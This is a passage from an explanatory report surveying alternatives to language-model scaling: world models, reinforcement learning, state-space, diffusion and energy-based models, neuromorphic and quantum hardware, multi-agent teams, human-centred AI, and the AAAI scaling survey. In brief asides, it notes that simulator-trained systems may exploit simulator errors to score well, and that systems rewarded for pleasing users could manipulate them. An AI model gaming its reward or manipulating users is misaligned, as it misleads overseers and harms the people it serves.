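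|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The two π models are vision-language-action models, which means that developers took a model of pictures and text and trained it to produce robot movements. Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the goals and training differ. They suspect that the π models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in the robot data used to fine-tune them.

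Making models larger may not be enough for the harder tasks. The two-level planner moved a cup successfully 70% of the time after training on about 130 hours of robot data, while the largest RoboJEPA succeeded 27% of the time at pick-and-place after training on thousands of hours. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Zholus and colleagues also found that their models' errors were already close to the minimum predicted by the scaling law, so more computation with the same data and training method would gain little. Training the models to predict further ahead, however, lowered that minimum.

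Another obstacle is that these predictors give only one answer, even when the future is uncertain. If a ball could roll left or right, the prediction may be a compromise that matches neither. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a version that predicts a range of futures, but researchers have studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

This pathway relies entirely on deep learning. The encoders and predictors in V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and RoboJEPA are all transformers trained to reduce an error on data.

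LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue this idea. According to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he argues that the physical world is too chaotic for text-based designs and that an intelligent machine needs persistent memory and a grasp of what its actions will do. He grants that language models are good at writing code and will become more useful. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in seed funding. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1 billion for its own world models. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company is starting with fundamental research and shouldn't be expected to have a product within months. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company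 to raise money, which is a good reason not to count funding announcements as evidence for the technology.

### What a body or a simulator adds

A model can learn from video that cups fall, but video doesn't show how heavy a cup is or how hard the hand is gripping it. A robot can measure both, and it can also choose an action and see what follows, which helps separate causes from coincidences. Jensen and colleagues expect this kind of experience to give embodied AI a more robust common sense about objects and space than language models have.

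Robot experience is scarce. Zholus and colleagues gathered 23 public datasets but found only 6,692 hours of recorded actions, less than 1% of the hours of video that V-JEPA 2 learned from. Robots also wear out, run short of power and can hurt people while they learn. Developers therefore also train them in simulators, where a thousand copies can practise at once and mistakes do no physical damage.

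A robot trained in a simulator can perform worse in the real world, a loss engineers call the sim-to-real gap. Suppose a simulated hand learns to hold cups with the lightest grip that works. If the simulated cups are slightly less slippery than real ones, a real hand using that grip will drop them. Learning can make this worse, because a system trained to get high scores may exploit any error in the simulator that makes a task easier.

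A common remedy is to vary the simulator's friction, object weights and lighting at random during training, in the hope that real conditions fall within the range. The robot then learns behaviours that work tolerably well in many conditions, such as gripping every cup a little too hard. This helps less when the simulator leaves something out entirely, as it may with cloth or liquids.

Joint-embedding models can reduce the gap between simulation and the real world by learning mainly from recordings of real robots. In the RoboJEPA data, only 482 of the 6,692 hours of actions came from simulation. The published scores do not measure the remaining gap, because the simulated and real tasks differed.

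### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, think human data is the main limitation. They argue that a system that imitates people can become competent at many things but will not discover what people don't know. They also say that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They want AI to generate its own data by acting, as AlphaProof did. As a system becomes more skilled, it can attempt harder problems, which improves the data.

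Silver and Sutton want a system to learn continuously over months or years through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. A chatbot, by contrast, typically starts each conversation with little or no memory of earlier ones.

Silver and Sutton's most important proposal is to train systems on "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of an answer, given before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and say that it prevents a system from finding a strategy better than the raters can recognise. For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake can report a grounded reward. A health assistant might learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

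A measurement can be grounded and still be a poor goal. The tutor could raise exam marks by drilling past papers so heavily that the student comes to hate Spanish. Silver and Sutton propose letting a neural network choose and combine the signals according to the user's aim, and adjusting that network when the user is dissatisfied. This restores human judgement, but people judge the system's actions after seeing the consequences instead of before. It should work well when people notice bad results quickly, and less well when harm takes years to appear or falls on somebody else.

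The strongest results so far come from subjects where a computer can calculate the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct final answers, without giving it worked solutions at this stage of training. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Silver and Sutton cite this work and AlphaProof as a sign that the change they want may already have begun.

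Trial and error takes many attempts when success is rare. If a task has ten steps with five options at each step, and only one sequence works, a system that chooses at random will need nearly ten million attempts on average. A simulator running a thousand attempts per second would finish them in under three hours, but a robot that needs a minute for each attempt would take more than 18 years. Even after a success, a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps mattered, so the system needs many more attempts to find out.

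Transformer uses driving to illustrate how much experience current systems need to learn. Its writer passed her test after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. If she averaged 30 miles an hour, that is about 130,000 times as far as she drove. The difference is enormous, even though the comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, since she had spent her childhood learning to see, move and predict what other people would do. Waymo's total also exceeds the minimum needed to learn, because the cars keep adding miles as they carry paying passengers.

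World models might reduce the need for risky trial and error, because a system can test actions in its own predictions before taking them in reality. Silver and Sutton also recommend world models, so their pathway overlaps with LeCun's. The main difference is that LeCun's systems learn chiefly by predicting what they observe, while Silver and Sutton's learn chiefly by pursuing rewards.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to use neural networks, but the systems that Silver and Sutton cite as examples mostly do. They say that today's technology is already a strong enough foundation with the right algorithms. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026) mentions a reported seed round of around $1 billion, but it is a post on a personal website and a weak source for the figure. The company's existence doesn't yet show whether grounded rewards work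 outside mathematics, programming and games.

### Replacing the transformer

The pathways so far mostly change what a network learns from, or what surrounds it. Other researchers want to change the network that processes a sequence, because the computation needed for the transformer's attention mechanism grows faster than the length of the text. Attention compares each word (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of a word) with every word before it. A text of 1,000 words needs about 500,000 comparisons in each layer, while a text 100 times longer needs about five billion, or 10,000 times as many. The model also has to store numbers for every earlier word while it writes.

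A state-space model keeps a running summary instead, and updates it once per word:

h_t = A·h_{t−1} + B·x_t
y_t = C·h_t

Here x_t is the current input, h_t is the summary (called the state), and y_t is the output. A determines how much of the old state is kept, B determines how the new input changes the state, and C determines what the model reads out of it. Processing 100 times as much text takes 100 times as many updates, but the state stays the same size.

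If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, 35% of a word's original contribution remains after ten words and only 0.5% after 50. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's *Mamba* (2023) improved on this by letting the update depend on the input, so the network can learn to store a name almost unchanged and let filler words fade quickly.

A state of fixed size can hold only a fixed amount of information, whatever the setting of A. If a contract mentions an account number on page 2 and the question about it comes on page 300, the model must have kept the number before anything indicated that it would be needed. A transformer can look it up when the question comes. Many developers therefore combine the two designs. IBM's Granite 4.0 models of 2025 use nine Mamba layers for each attention layer, and IBM says that they can need over 70% less memory than transformers for long texts and several users at once.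 The advantage is small for short texts, because most of a transformer's computation then goes into parts of the network other than attention.

Diffusion language models address another kind of slowness. An ordinary language model generates one word at a time, so 1,000 words require 1,000 runs of the network. A typical diffusion model starts with 1,000 blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats the process for the remaining blanks. It might finish in 50 runs, though each run has to process the whole text.

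Filling several blanks at once can produce nonsense. Suppose a sentence needs a two-word city name, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. The model gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If it fills both independently, half of the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". Filling one blank first avoids the mistake but takes another run of the model, so there is a tradeoff between speed and quality.

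In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and found it competitive with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size. Inception Labs, which develops diffusion language models, reported in 2025 that its coding model could write over 1,000 tokens a second on a single Nvidia processor. These results show that language modelling doesn't depend on writing from left to right, but they don't establish that diffusion models reason better. Most diffusion language models also still use a transformer to make their predictions.

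Energy-based models change how a system arrives at an answer. The network takes a question x and a possible answer y, and produces a single number E(x, y), the energy, which should be low when the two fit together. To answer a question, the system starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it to lower the energy:

y ← y − η·∂E/∂y

where η is the size of the step. This resembles training, except that it adjusts the answer and leaves the weights alone. The system can take more steps on a hard question than on an easy one. The robot planners that search for the smallest distance to a goal picture already do something similar, and *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* calls that distance an energy.

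Training these models is difficult for the same reason that joint-embedding models collapse. If training only lowers the energy of correct answers, the network can give everything a low energy. It must also learn to give wrong answers a high energy, and there are far more wrong answers than anyone could list. The search can also stop at an answer that is better than its neighbours but still bad. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone et al., 2025) reported a design that improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer as it was scaled up. But the models tested were far smaller than the leading ones, and the network was itself a transformer.

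### Absorption into language models

Supporters of language models can reply that developers don't have to choose between language models and these pathways, because they are already adding the useful parts of the pathways to language models. DeepSeek added trial-and-error learning to one. Developers routinely let language models call calculators and other symbolic programs. Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, which then answered questions about videos better than other models of its size on several tests. Transformer notes that leading language models are getting better at breaking a large goal into smaller steps, although they are often unreliable on long tasks. It adds that they may reach AGI before any alternative is ready.

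This reply is strongest against experience-driven learning, since Silver and Sutton themselves expect the change to reach language models. It is weaker against LeCun, who wants the world model to do the planning. Attaching a video encoder to a language model improves what the system can perceive, but the language model still produces the answer one word at a time.

Robots offer the most direct test of that difference, because vision-language-action models grew out of language-model research. So far the two approaches have performed similarly. In the experiments with two-level planning, the world model moved the cup in 70% of trials and π0.5 in 68%, although the world model did much better with the box (60% against 36%). The world model had far less training data, but it also received a picture of the finished scene, which shows where the cup should go in more detail than a written instruction.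 A fairer trial would give both systems the same robot data, the same form of goal and the same time to act.

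## Which pathways would change the hardware or how a system is put together?

Neuromorphic and quantum AI need different hardware from the processors that run today's language models. Multi-agent and human-centred AI could use the same processors, and even the same models, but change how models work with each other or with people. World models, trial-and-error learning and new sequence architectures can also run on today's processors.

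### Neurons that fire

Neuromorphic engineers want to reduce the power that deep networks use. An ordinary artificial neuron produces a number every time the network runs, even if its input hasn't changed. A spiking neuron, like a biological one, accumulates input until it reaches a threshold, then sends a brief pulse, or spike.

In the usual model, the neuron holds a charge that slowly leaks away. Suppose it keeps half its charge from one step to the next, receives an input of 0.6 at every step and fires when the charge reaches 1:

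- Step 1: the charge is 0.6.
- Step 2: half of 0.6 remains, and the new input raises it to 0.9.
- Step 3: half of 0.9 remains, and the new input raises it to 1.05. The neuron fires and its charge returns to 0.

If the input continues, the neuron fires again at steps 6 and 9. With an input of 0.8, it would fire every second step. With 0.4, it would never fire, because the leak would keep the charge below 0.8. The timing of the spikes therefore carries information about the strength of the input.

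Spikes can save energy because a silent neuron causes almost no work. Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others. An ordinary chip does a million multiplications to pass their signals on. If only 50 neurons fire, a neuromorphic chip does 50,000 additions, since a spike is a 1 and the chip only adds the weight. But a spiking network may need many steps to reach an answer. If 50 neurons fire at each step, 20 steps take a million additions, which removes most of the energy saving.

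Neuromorphic chips store a model's weights beside the circuits that use them. A graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI, has to keep fetching weights from separate memory, which takes energy. Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip, supports up to a million neurons and 120 million connections, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Hala Point, the largest system built from Loihi 2 chips, combines 1,152 of them.

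### What the energy figures cover

In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, Hajizada, Rager and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Intel, measured a system that learns to recognise 40 kinds of object from video. For each frame, the system predicts what the object is and then learns from the correct label. This took 0.33 milliseconds and 0.05 millijoules per frame on Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip. Nearly the same algorithm took 1.39 milliseconds and 9.15 millijoules on a small Nvidia GPU designed for devices such as robots, so the GPU was about four times slower and used 183 times as much energy. The Loihi 2 version was slightly less accurate, with 90% against 93% at the end of the longer test.

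Loihi 2 used less energy than the GPU despite performing more than six times as many operations, because it ran them at low power and right next to the memory. The GPU also had only one frame to process, so it spent most of its time launching calculations rather than doing arithmetic. A data centre can spread that overhead over many requests, so this result doesn't imply a 183-fold saving there.

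Skipping learning updates did not always save time. Learning once per frame, instead of at each of the 20 steps the chip spent on it, made the whole process 5.6 times faster. But updating only the neuron that had recognised the object saved no time, because the chip still read every connection that could learn.

The measurements also exclude the part that uses the most energy. Before the learning step, an ordinary neural network turns each frame into 1,280 numbers. On the small GPU, this took 6.7 to 24 millijoules, depending on the precision of the arithmetic and excluding idle power. Counted the same way, the learning step took 1.15 millijoules on the GPU, or 5% to 15% of the total. Moving only the learning step to Loihi 2 therefore can't save more than that.

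The savings look smaller for language models. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million parameters that keeps a running state instead of using attention. Most of its weights have only three possible values, so the chip can add instead of multiply. They estimate that it uses 405 millijoules to generate each token on Loihi 2, while two transformers of roughly similar size used at least 719 on the small GPU. The estimate comes from a preliminary implementation, and the comparison changes the model as well as the chip. The adapted model averaged about 40% on six language tests, while one of the transformers averaged 51%, probably because its developers had trained it better. The energy figures support only about a twofold saving, although *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) mentions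 savings of up to tenfold for language models on Loihi 2.

GPUs are most efficient when they can process many tokens at once. When the same 370-million-parameter model read a text of 16,000 tokens, it used 0.9 millijoules per token on a large data-centre GPU and an estimated 3.7 on Loihi 2. The result reversed for writing, because the model has to produce tokens one at a time, and the GPU used about 24 times as much energy as Loihi 2.

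IBM's NorthPole chip keeps its memory beside its processing circuits but doesn't use spikes, so it can run ordinary language models once engineers reduce the models' numerical precision. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that draws 30 kilowatts. It runs three copies of an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. That is very fast, but the model can't do anything on NorthPole that it couldn't do on a GPU.

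Each copy of the model takes up 84 cards because a NorthPole chip has only 224 megabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, the model's weights need about 4 gigabytes, which would fit easily on one ordinary GPU. Fellous and colleagues consider memory a main reason neuromorphic chips still handle only small recognition tasks. On-chip memory costs more than 20 times as much per bit as the type GPUs rely on. Fellous and colleagues also question whether spikes should remain all-or-nothing, and suggest small packets of several bits instead. Loihi 2 already allows spikes that carry a number, and Hajizada and colleagues used them.

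Jensen and colleagues add that results can vary between runs and between machines, and that the field has few standard methods and benchmarks. For now, neuromorphic chips are most attractive in small, always-on devices. A vision chip called Speck, for example, needs 0.7 to 15 milliwatts for typical tasks, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model*.

### Learning without a global error signal

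Training a spiking network is harder than running one. Deep networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. All-or-nothing spikes interfere with this because a small change to a weight usually has no effect on them, which gives no indication of whether to raise or lower the weight. In the example above, any input between about 0.58 and 0.66 makes the neuron fire at the third step. Backpropagation also sends error signals across the whole network, whereas neuromorphic chips work best when each part uses only nearby information.

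Brain-inspired learning rules avoid both problems by changing each connection according to local activity. Under the best-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. On its own, this rule picks up any recurring pattern, useful or not. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a "three-factor" rule that adds a reward or error signal shared by the whole network. The brain seems to do something similar through neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine adjust how neurons respond and learn.

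Rewards often come late, so each connection also keeps a fading record of its recent activity. *Scalable Learning in Structured Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks without Backpropagation* (2026) calls this record an eligibility trace. Suppose a trace starts at 1 and halves at every step. When a reward arrives, a connection that was active one step ago has a trace of 0.5 and one that was active three steps ago has 0.125, so the first changes four times as much. This is a sensible guess about which connection contributed more to the reward, but it will be wrong whenever the important decision came early.

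Fellous and colleagues hope that neuromodulation can also help AI keep learning without forgetting. A signal of novelty, for example, could tell the system when to learn, while some connections changed quickly and others slowly. Hajizada and colleagues built a simple version of this. Each neuron stores an example of an object, and an input that matches none of them recruits a new neuron. When a stored example matches, its weights change by

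Δw = α(r·x − |r|·y·w)

where w is the neuron's list of weights, x is the input, y measures how well they match, and α is the learning rate. The feedback r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first part moves the stored example towards the input or away from it, and the second stops the weights from growing without limit. Each weight needs only its own value, its own input, the neuron's activity and the feedback. The chip used a simplified version that stored each example once and never adjusted it, so the gradual learning has run only in simulation.

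This system also avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is working out which of a deep network's millions of connections helped produce a good outcome. A single shared reward doesn't provide that information. The system learns only in its last layer, and a network trained in the ordinary way supplies everything before it. Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrain*, find that purely local rules with rewards still work only in shallow networks and on simple tasks. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) also reports that three-factor rules learn slowly.

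Another local method, Forward-Forward, gives each layer its own training objective, so no error has to travel back from the output. *The Price of Locality* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds two structural limits in current versions. More optimisation can't reduce the training error below a certain level, and the layers' representations collapse. Local rules can therefore fall further behind backpropagation as networks become deeper and larger.

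Most developers of large spiking networks therefore return to backpropagation in some form. They may treat the sudden spike as a smooth slope during training, or train an ordinary network on GPUs and convert it, using a spiking neuron's firing rate to represent the original neuron's output. Early conversions of deep image-recognition networks needed up to about 2,500 steps per picture, which removed much of the energy saving. Newer methods can use as few as four steps. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes the same pattern across many families of neural network: researchers have found many new ways for networks to compute, but the largest networks still learn by backpropagation or something close to it.

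Supporters of local learning rules can fairly object that the rules are compared with backpropagation on GPUs, which suit the large, regular batches of arithmetic that backpropagation needs and handle scattered local updates badly. Chips better suited to local updates might allow larger experiments, but they wouldn't remove the limits that *The Price of Locality* derives, because those limits come from the learning method.

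### Quantum machines

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum computer works with quantum bits, or qubits, which can be in a combination of both. Fully describing 10 qubits takes about a thousand numbers, and describing 50 takes about a million billion. Nobody can read these numbers out directly, because measuring the qubits gives a single string of ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out, so that the measurement probably gives a right one.

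Lov Grover's 1996 search algorithm shows what a quantum computer might gain. To find one right answer among a million unsorted possibilities, an ordinary computer needs about 500,000 tries on average, and Grover's method needs about 785 steps. But if each quantum step takes a thousand times as long as an ordinary try, the ordinary computer finishes first.

Jensen and colleagues see possible uses for quantum computers in search and optimisation (finding the best setting of many variables). Quantum computers might also simulate physical processes more accurately, because they can use atomic physics directly instead of approximating it. That could help AI systems that plan with a world model. But chemists and engineers want accurate simulations too, so this would be a general advance in computing that AI could use. Jensen and colleagues report no AI task on which a quantum computer has outperformed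 an ordinary one, and they describe three obstacles.

Someone first has to translate the problem into a form the machine can handle. For a school timetable with 100 lessons and 40 time slots, the simplest translation has a yes-or-no variable for every combination of lesson and slot, or 4,000 variables. Numbering the slots in binary would reduce this to 600, but rules such as "no teacher has two lessons at once" would then be more complicated to express.

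Moving data in and out of a quantum computer is slow and introduces errors, and it can take more time than the quantum step saves. If the machine had to load a million records one at a time before searching them, an ordinary computer could finish the search before the loading was done.

Quantum computers also have too few usable qubits. Some commercial machines have thousands of physical qubits, but they need many of them to correct errors, which leaves far fewer for the calculation. They therefore still can't directly solve the simple version of the timetable, which has 4,000 variables.

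### Teams of agents

Multi-agent AI can run on existing hardware. Jensen and colleagues think that a single language model does less well on tasks that take many steps, need different kinds of expertise or involve a changing situation. In a team, one agent can divide up the work, several others can work on the parts at the same time, and another can check the results.

Having one agent check another's work helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose a coding agent gets 20% of its programs wrong, and a critic catches 70% of the faulty ones, which the coder then repairs. Only 6% of the programs are still wrong. If both agents are copies of the same model, the critic may miss the same errors as the coder. A critic that caught only 20% of the faulty programs would leave 16% wrong and still use extra computation.

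Communication becomes a problem as teams of agents grow. Five agents form 10 pairs, but 50 form 1,225, so designers have to restrict which agents can message each other. The agents also need shared definitions. If a coding agent calls a program "finished" once it runs, but the planning agent thinks "finished" means the program has passed its tests, the team may deliver something broken. Jensen and colleagues want standard vocabularies, better ways to divide tasks and settle conflicts, and agents that learn to cooperate from experience.

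Most systems now sold or described as multi-agent AI are teams of language models. In the Anthropic research system that Jensen and colleagues cite, for example, a lead model divides a question among other models that search in parallel. The specialist models in such teams often differ only in their instructions and tools, so this part of the pathway has merged with the current paradigm, and any improvement in language models also improves the team.

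Some work on multi-agent systems doesn't depend on language models. Researchers studied agents that negotiate and compete long before language models existed, and agents that manage stock or deliveries in a supply chain don't need to write fluent prose. A team of agents that worked out its own division of labour would also depart further from current systems than one that follows roles written by a developer. To find out whether teamwork adds anything, researchers should compare a team with a single model that gets the same amount of computation, since a team given more may do better for that reason alone.

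### Working with people

Human-centred AI starts from the idea that people and machines are good at different things. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each diagnose 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. In 96% of cases, at least one of them is right. To benefit from this, the doctor needs a way to judge which diagnosis is right when the two differ. Choosing at random would give the correct diagnosis 80% of the time, the same as either alone.

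Jensen and colleagues say that most research on such teams concerns interfaces and user experience. They want systems with social intelligence, which would notice social cues, infer what a colleague knows or feels, and keep track of relationships in a group. Such a system might realise that the doctor had missed a test result, or that a junior colleague disagreed but didn't want to say so. Research on social robots has gone furthest in this direction, but few of its lessons have reached the rest of AI.

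The main obstacle is that no one has worked out how to build in social understanding from the start. Jensen and colleagues point out that social and solitary animal species differ greatly in their mental abilities, which suggests that AI designed to be social would differ from today's. This is suggestive but weak evidence, because animals evolved under pressures that AI doesn't face, and language models have learned from huge amounts of text in which people argue, comfort and deceive each other. Choosing the right training target is also hard. A system that reads emotions well can use them to manipulate people, so rewarding it for pleasing its users could produce the opposite of what Jensen and colleagues intend.

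Human-centred AI is partly a route to more capable AI. A machine would need social understanding to teach or manage people, so that ability counts towards Nilsson's test of doing most paid work. But the goal of human-centred AI is a better team, and a system that made doctors much more accurate could meet that goal and still fail Nilsson's test because it couldn't treat patients on its own.

### New abilities or lower costs

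A pathway may promise new abilities or the same abilities for less money or energy. One way to tell which is to ask whether an ordinary computer with plenty of time and power could run the same software and do the same things.

| Pathway | Main promise | Could ordinary computers do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic chips | Lower cost, especially in energy | Yes, they can simulate spiking networks |
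| Brain-inspired learning rules | A new ability, learning continually without forgetting | Yes, if the rules work |
| Quantum AI | Much faster answers to some problems | In principle, but some problems could take impossibly long |
| Multi-agent AI | Better results from existing models | Yes |
| Human-centred AI | Social understanding and better joint work | Yes |

Hajizada and colleagues' experiment shows why it helps to separate the chip from the learning method: their algorithm reduced forgetting, and the chip made it more efficient to run. They measured forgetting as the average fall from a system's best accuracy on each object to its final accuracy. The fall was 0.65 for a network trained in the usual way on one object after another, and 0.13 for their system on Loihi 2. On ordinary processors, their algorithm forgot slightly less, with a fall of 0.11.

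A large enough saving can still make new things possible. For example, a chip that learns on a few milliwatts would let a drone learn on board instead of relying on a data centre. Cheaper computation could also make larger models affordable, but under the early scaling law for language models, even ten times as much computation would lower the loss by only about 11%. To contribute even this improvement, neuromorphic chips would have to become good at training large models, and so far they mostly run networks trained on GPUs.

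## Do experts' doubts about scaling show that an alternative is needed?

Neuromorphic chips, quantum computers and world models are necessary for human-level AI only if improving today's methods won't achieve it. Many researchers doubt that improving them will be enough. The most quoted figure comes from a survey by AAAI, the society whose Fellows the CCC consulted about its six futures. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

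### The survey behind the 76%

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, recruited 24 experienced researchers to describe where the field was heading. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and AAAI (2025) published their report in March as *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. It has 17 chapters on topics from reasoning to geopolitics. The panel also surveyed the wider AAAI community, and 475 people responded.

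According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Neither label specifies a probability, so someone who gave scaling a 25% chance could reasonably have picked "unlikely".

Journalists turned this answer into stronger claims. The Decoder's headline is about language models, though the question covered all current approaches. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, which first appeared in Nature, opens with the claim that the vast majority of members said neural networks alone would not be enough. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributes its headline to "a panel of hundreds of artificial intelligence researchers", but the panel was small and the hundreds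 only answered a survey. A respondent in the 76% could reject all three versions if she thought, for instance, that language models will reach AGI after one or two more inventions as important as the transformer.

### Who answered

Respondents could choose which topics to answer, and The Decoder does not report how many answered the question about scaling. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI. With a random sample of all 475 respondents, the margin of error would be just under 4 percentage points. If only 31% answered the scaling question, or about 147 people, the margin would be about 7 points, and there would still be a clear majority.

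Self-selection could matter much more. Suppose AAAI's members are evenly split, but those who doubt scaling are three times as likely to answer. Doubters would then make up 75% of the respondents, almost exactly the published figure. Nobody has shown that response rates differed this much, but the margin of error can't rule it out, because its formula assumes that respondents were picked at random. The panel gives a similar warning about its questions on embodied AI, where 75% of those who answered agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research.

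Where respondents work probably matters less. Of all respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the companies that build the largest models employed only a small share of them. If the same mix of people answered the scaling question and only half of the corporate researchers had doubts, about 82% of everyone else must have had them. Giving the two groups equal weight would then lower the total from 76% to 66%, which is still a majority.

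Several panel members had long worked on alternatives or criticised language models. Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-chaired the chapter on reasoning, helped create a well-known planning test on which language models did badly. In *Rebalancing Our AI Portfolio*, Forbus (2024) had described deep learning as only one of three current revolutions in AI, alongside knowledge graphs (huge stores of linked facts) and automated reasoning. No panel member listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an employer, although Peter Norvig of Google contributed to the chapter on AGI. The panel's experience with other methods is a good reason to consult it, but a panel drawn from the leading AI companies might well have viewed scaling differently.

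### Not enough, or the wrong method?

Even if the 76% are right, it only follows that AI needs something besides more computation, data and parameters. The survey question does not distinguish between adding to neural networks and replacing them.

The CCC's task force does not claim that neural networks must be abandoned either. Jensen and colleagues cite failures at planning and causal reasoning as signs that the limits of the current paradigm are becoming apparent, but they also write that a new generation of systems based on deep networks could improve both, along with robustness and long-term memory. AAAI's panel lists as an open question whether AGI-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

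Another result from the survey seems to favour symbolic AI as an alternative. Of the respondents to the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic AI, and 24.8% put the minimum at 75% or more. These percentages are hard to interpret because a system's symbolic share can be measured in different ways. In the DeepProbLog program that adds handwritten digits, the rule for addition takes one line, while the network that reads the digits has thousands of weights. The program is almost entirely neural by size, but that one line does all of the adding. A language model that writes and runs a Python program is just as hard to classify. Two researchers who expected the same system could therefore have given very different answers.

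The respondents also had a fairly loose idea of reasoning. Only 37.4% said that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and only 23.7% said that it must use a formal system and solver. So at least 38% wanted human-level reasoning to be half symbolic but didn't think reasoning requires a formal system and solver. This suggests that many of them had something broader in mind than the logic programs of the past.

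AAAI has argued for variety more than for any one successor. The panel devoted a chapter to the diversity of research approaches. In a submission to the US government the same year, AAAI (2025) wrote that language models have technical limitations and would benefit from ideas developed in other branches of AI. Like the CCC, it cited the history of neural networks. This argument doesn't depend on the 76%, because it can be sensible to explore several approaches even if each will probably fail.

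### The case that the method is at fault

To show that an alternative is needed, a sceptic has to explain why a fault comes from current deep learning itself and would remain despite larger models or modest changes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a leading advocate of neuro-symbolic AI, argues that deep learning alone won't produce human-like AI. On this view, neural networks recognise patterns well but cannot reliably form general rules and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Scientific American gives the example of image generators that draw hands with six fingers because they haven't learned that hands normally have five. Some researchers blame a lack of data or computing power instead. If they are right, the mistakes should fade as models grow, whereas if models lack the general rule, the mistakes should fade in common scenes but still appear in unusual ones.

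Marcus also tested a language model with Doug Lenat, who started the Cyc project in 1984 to write common sense down as logical statements. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The answer looked convincing, but one of its statements meant that the date had touched the object. In 2023 this was a reasonable warning that models can produce fluent nonsense, but it is weak evidence about current models, which routinely write long programs that run.

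The computer scientist Jiayuan Mao has better evidence for combining the two methods. In her system, a neural network recognises objects in a picture, and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She says a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that her system needs a tenth as many. With 7,000 examples, it gets 92% right. But the pictures show simple scenes of balls and cubes, where "behind" and "green" have clear meanings. Her former supervisor Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, wants to use symbols only where they help, and calls Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

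LeCun shares Marcus's doubts about larger language models, but he proposes world models instead of Marcus's neuro-symbolic approach, which he has called "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The disagreement goes back to at least the early 2010s, when, according to Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio hoped neural networks might do away with symbol manipulation altogether. A survey could count both Marcus and LeCun as doubters, but a funder who followed Marcus's advice would be backing something LeCun thinks won't work.

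François Chollet, who created the ARC series of tests, has a more general objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new instead. Each puzzle in the first two ARC tests shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The organisers keep some puzzles private so that developers can't train on them.

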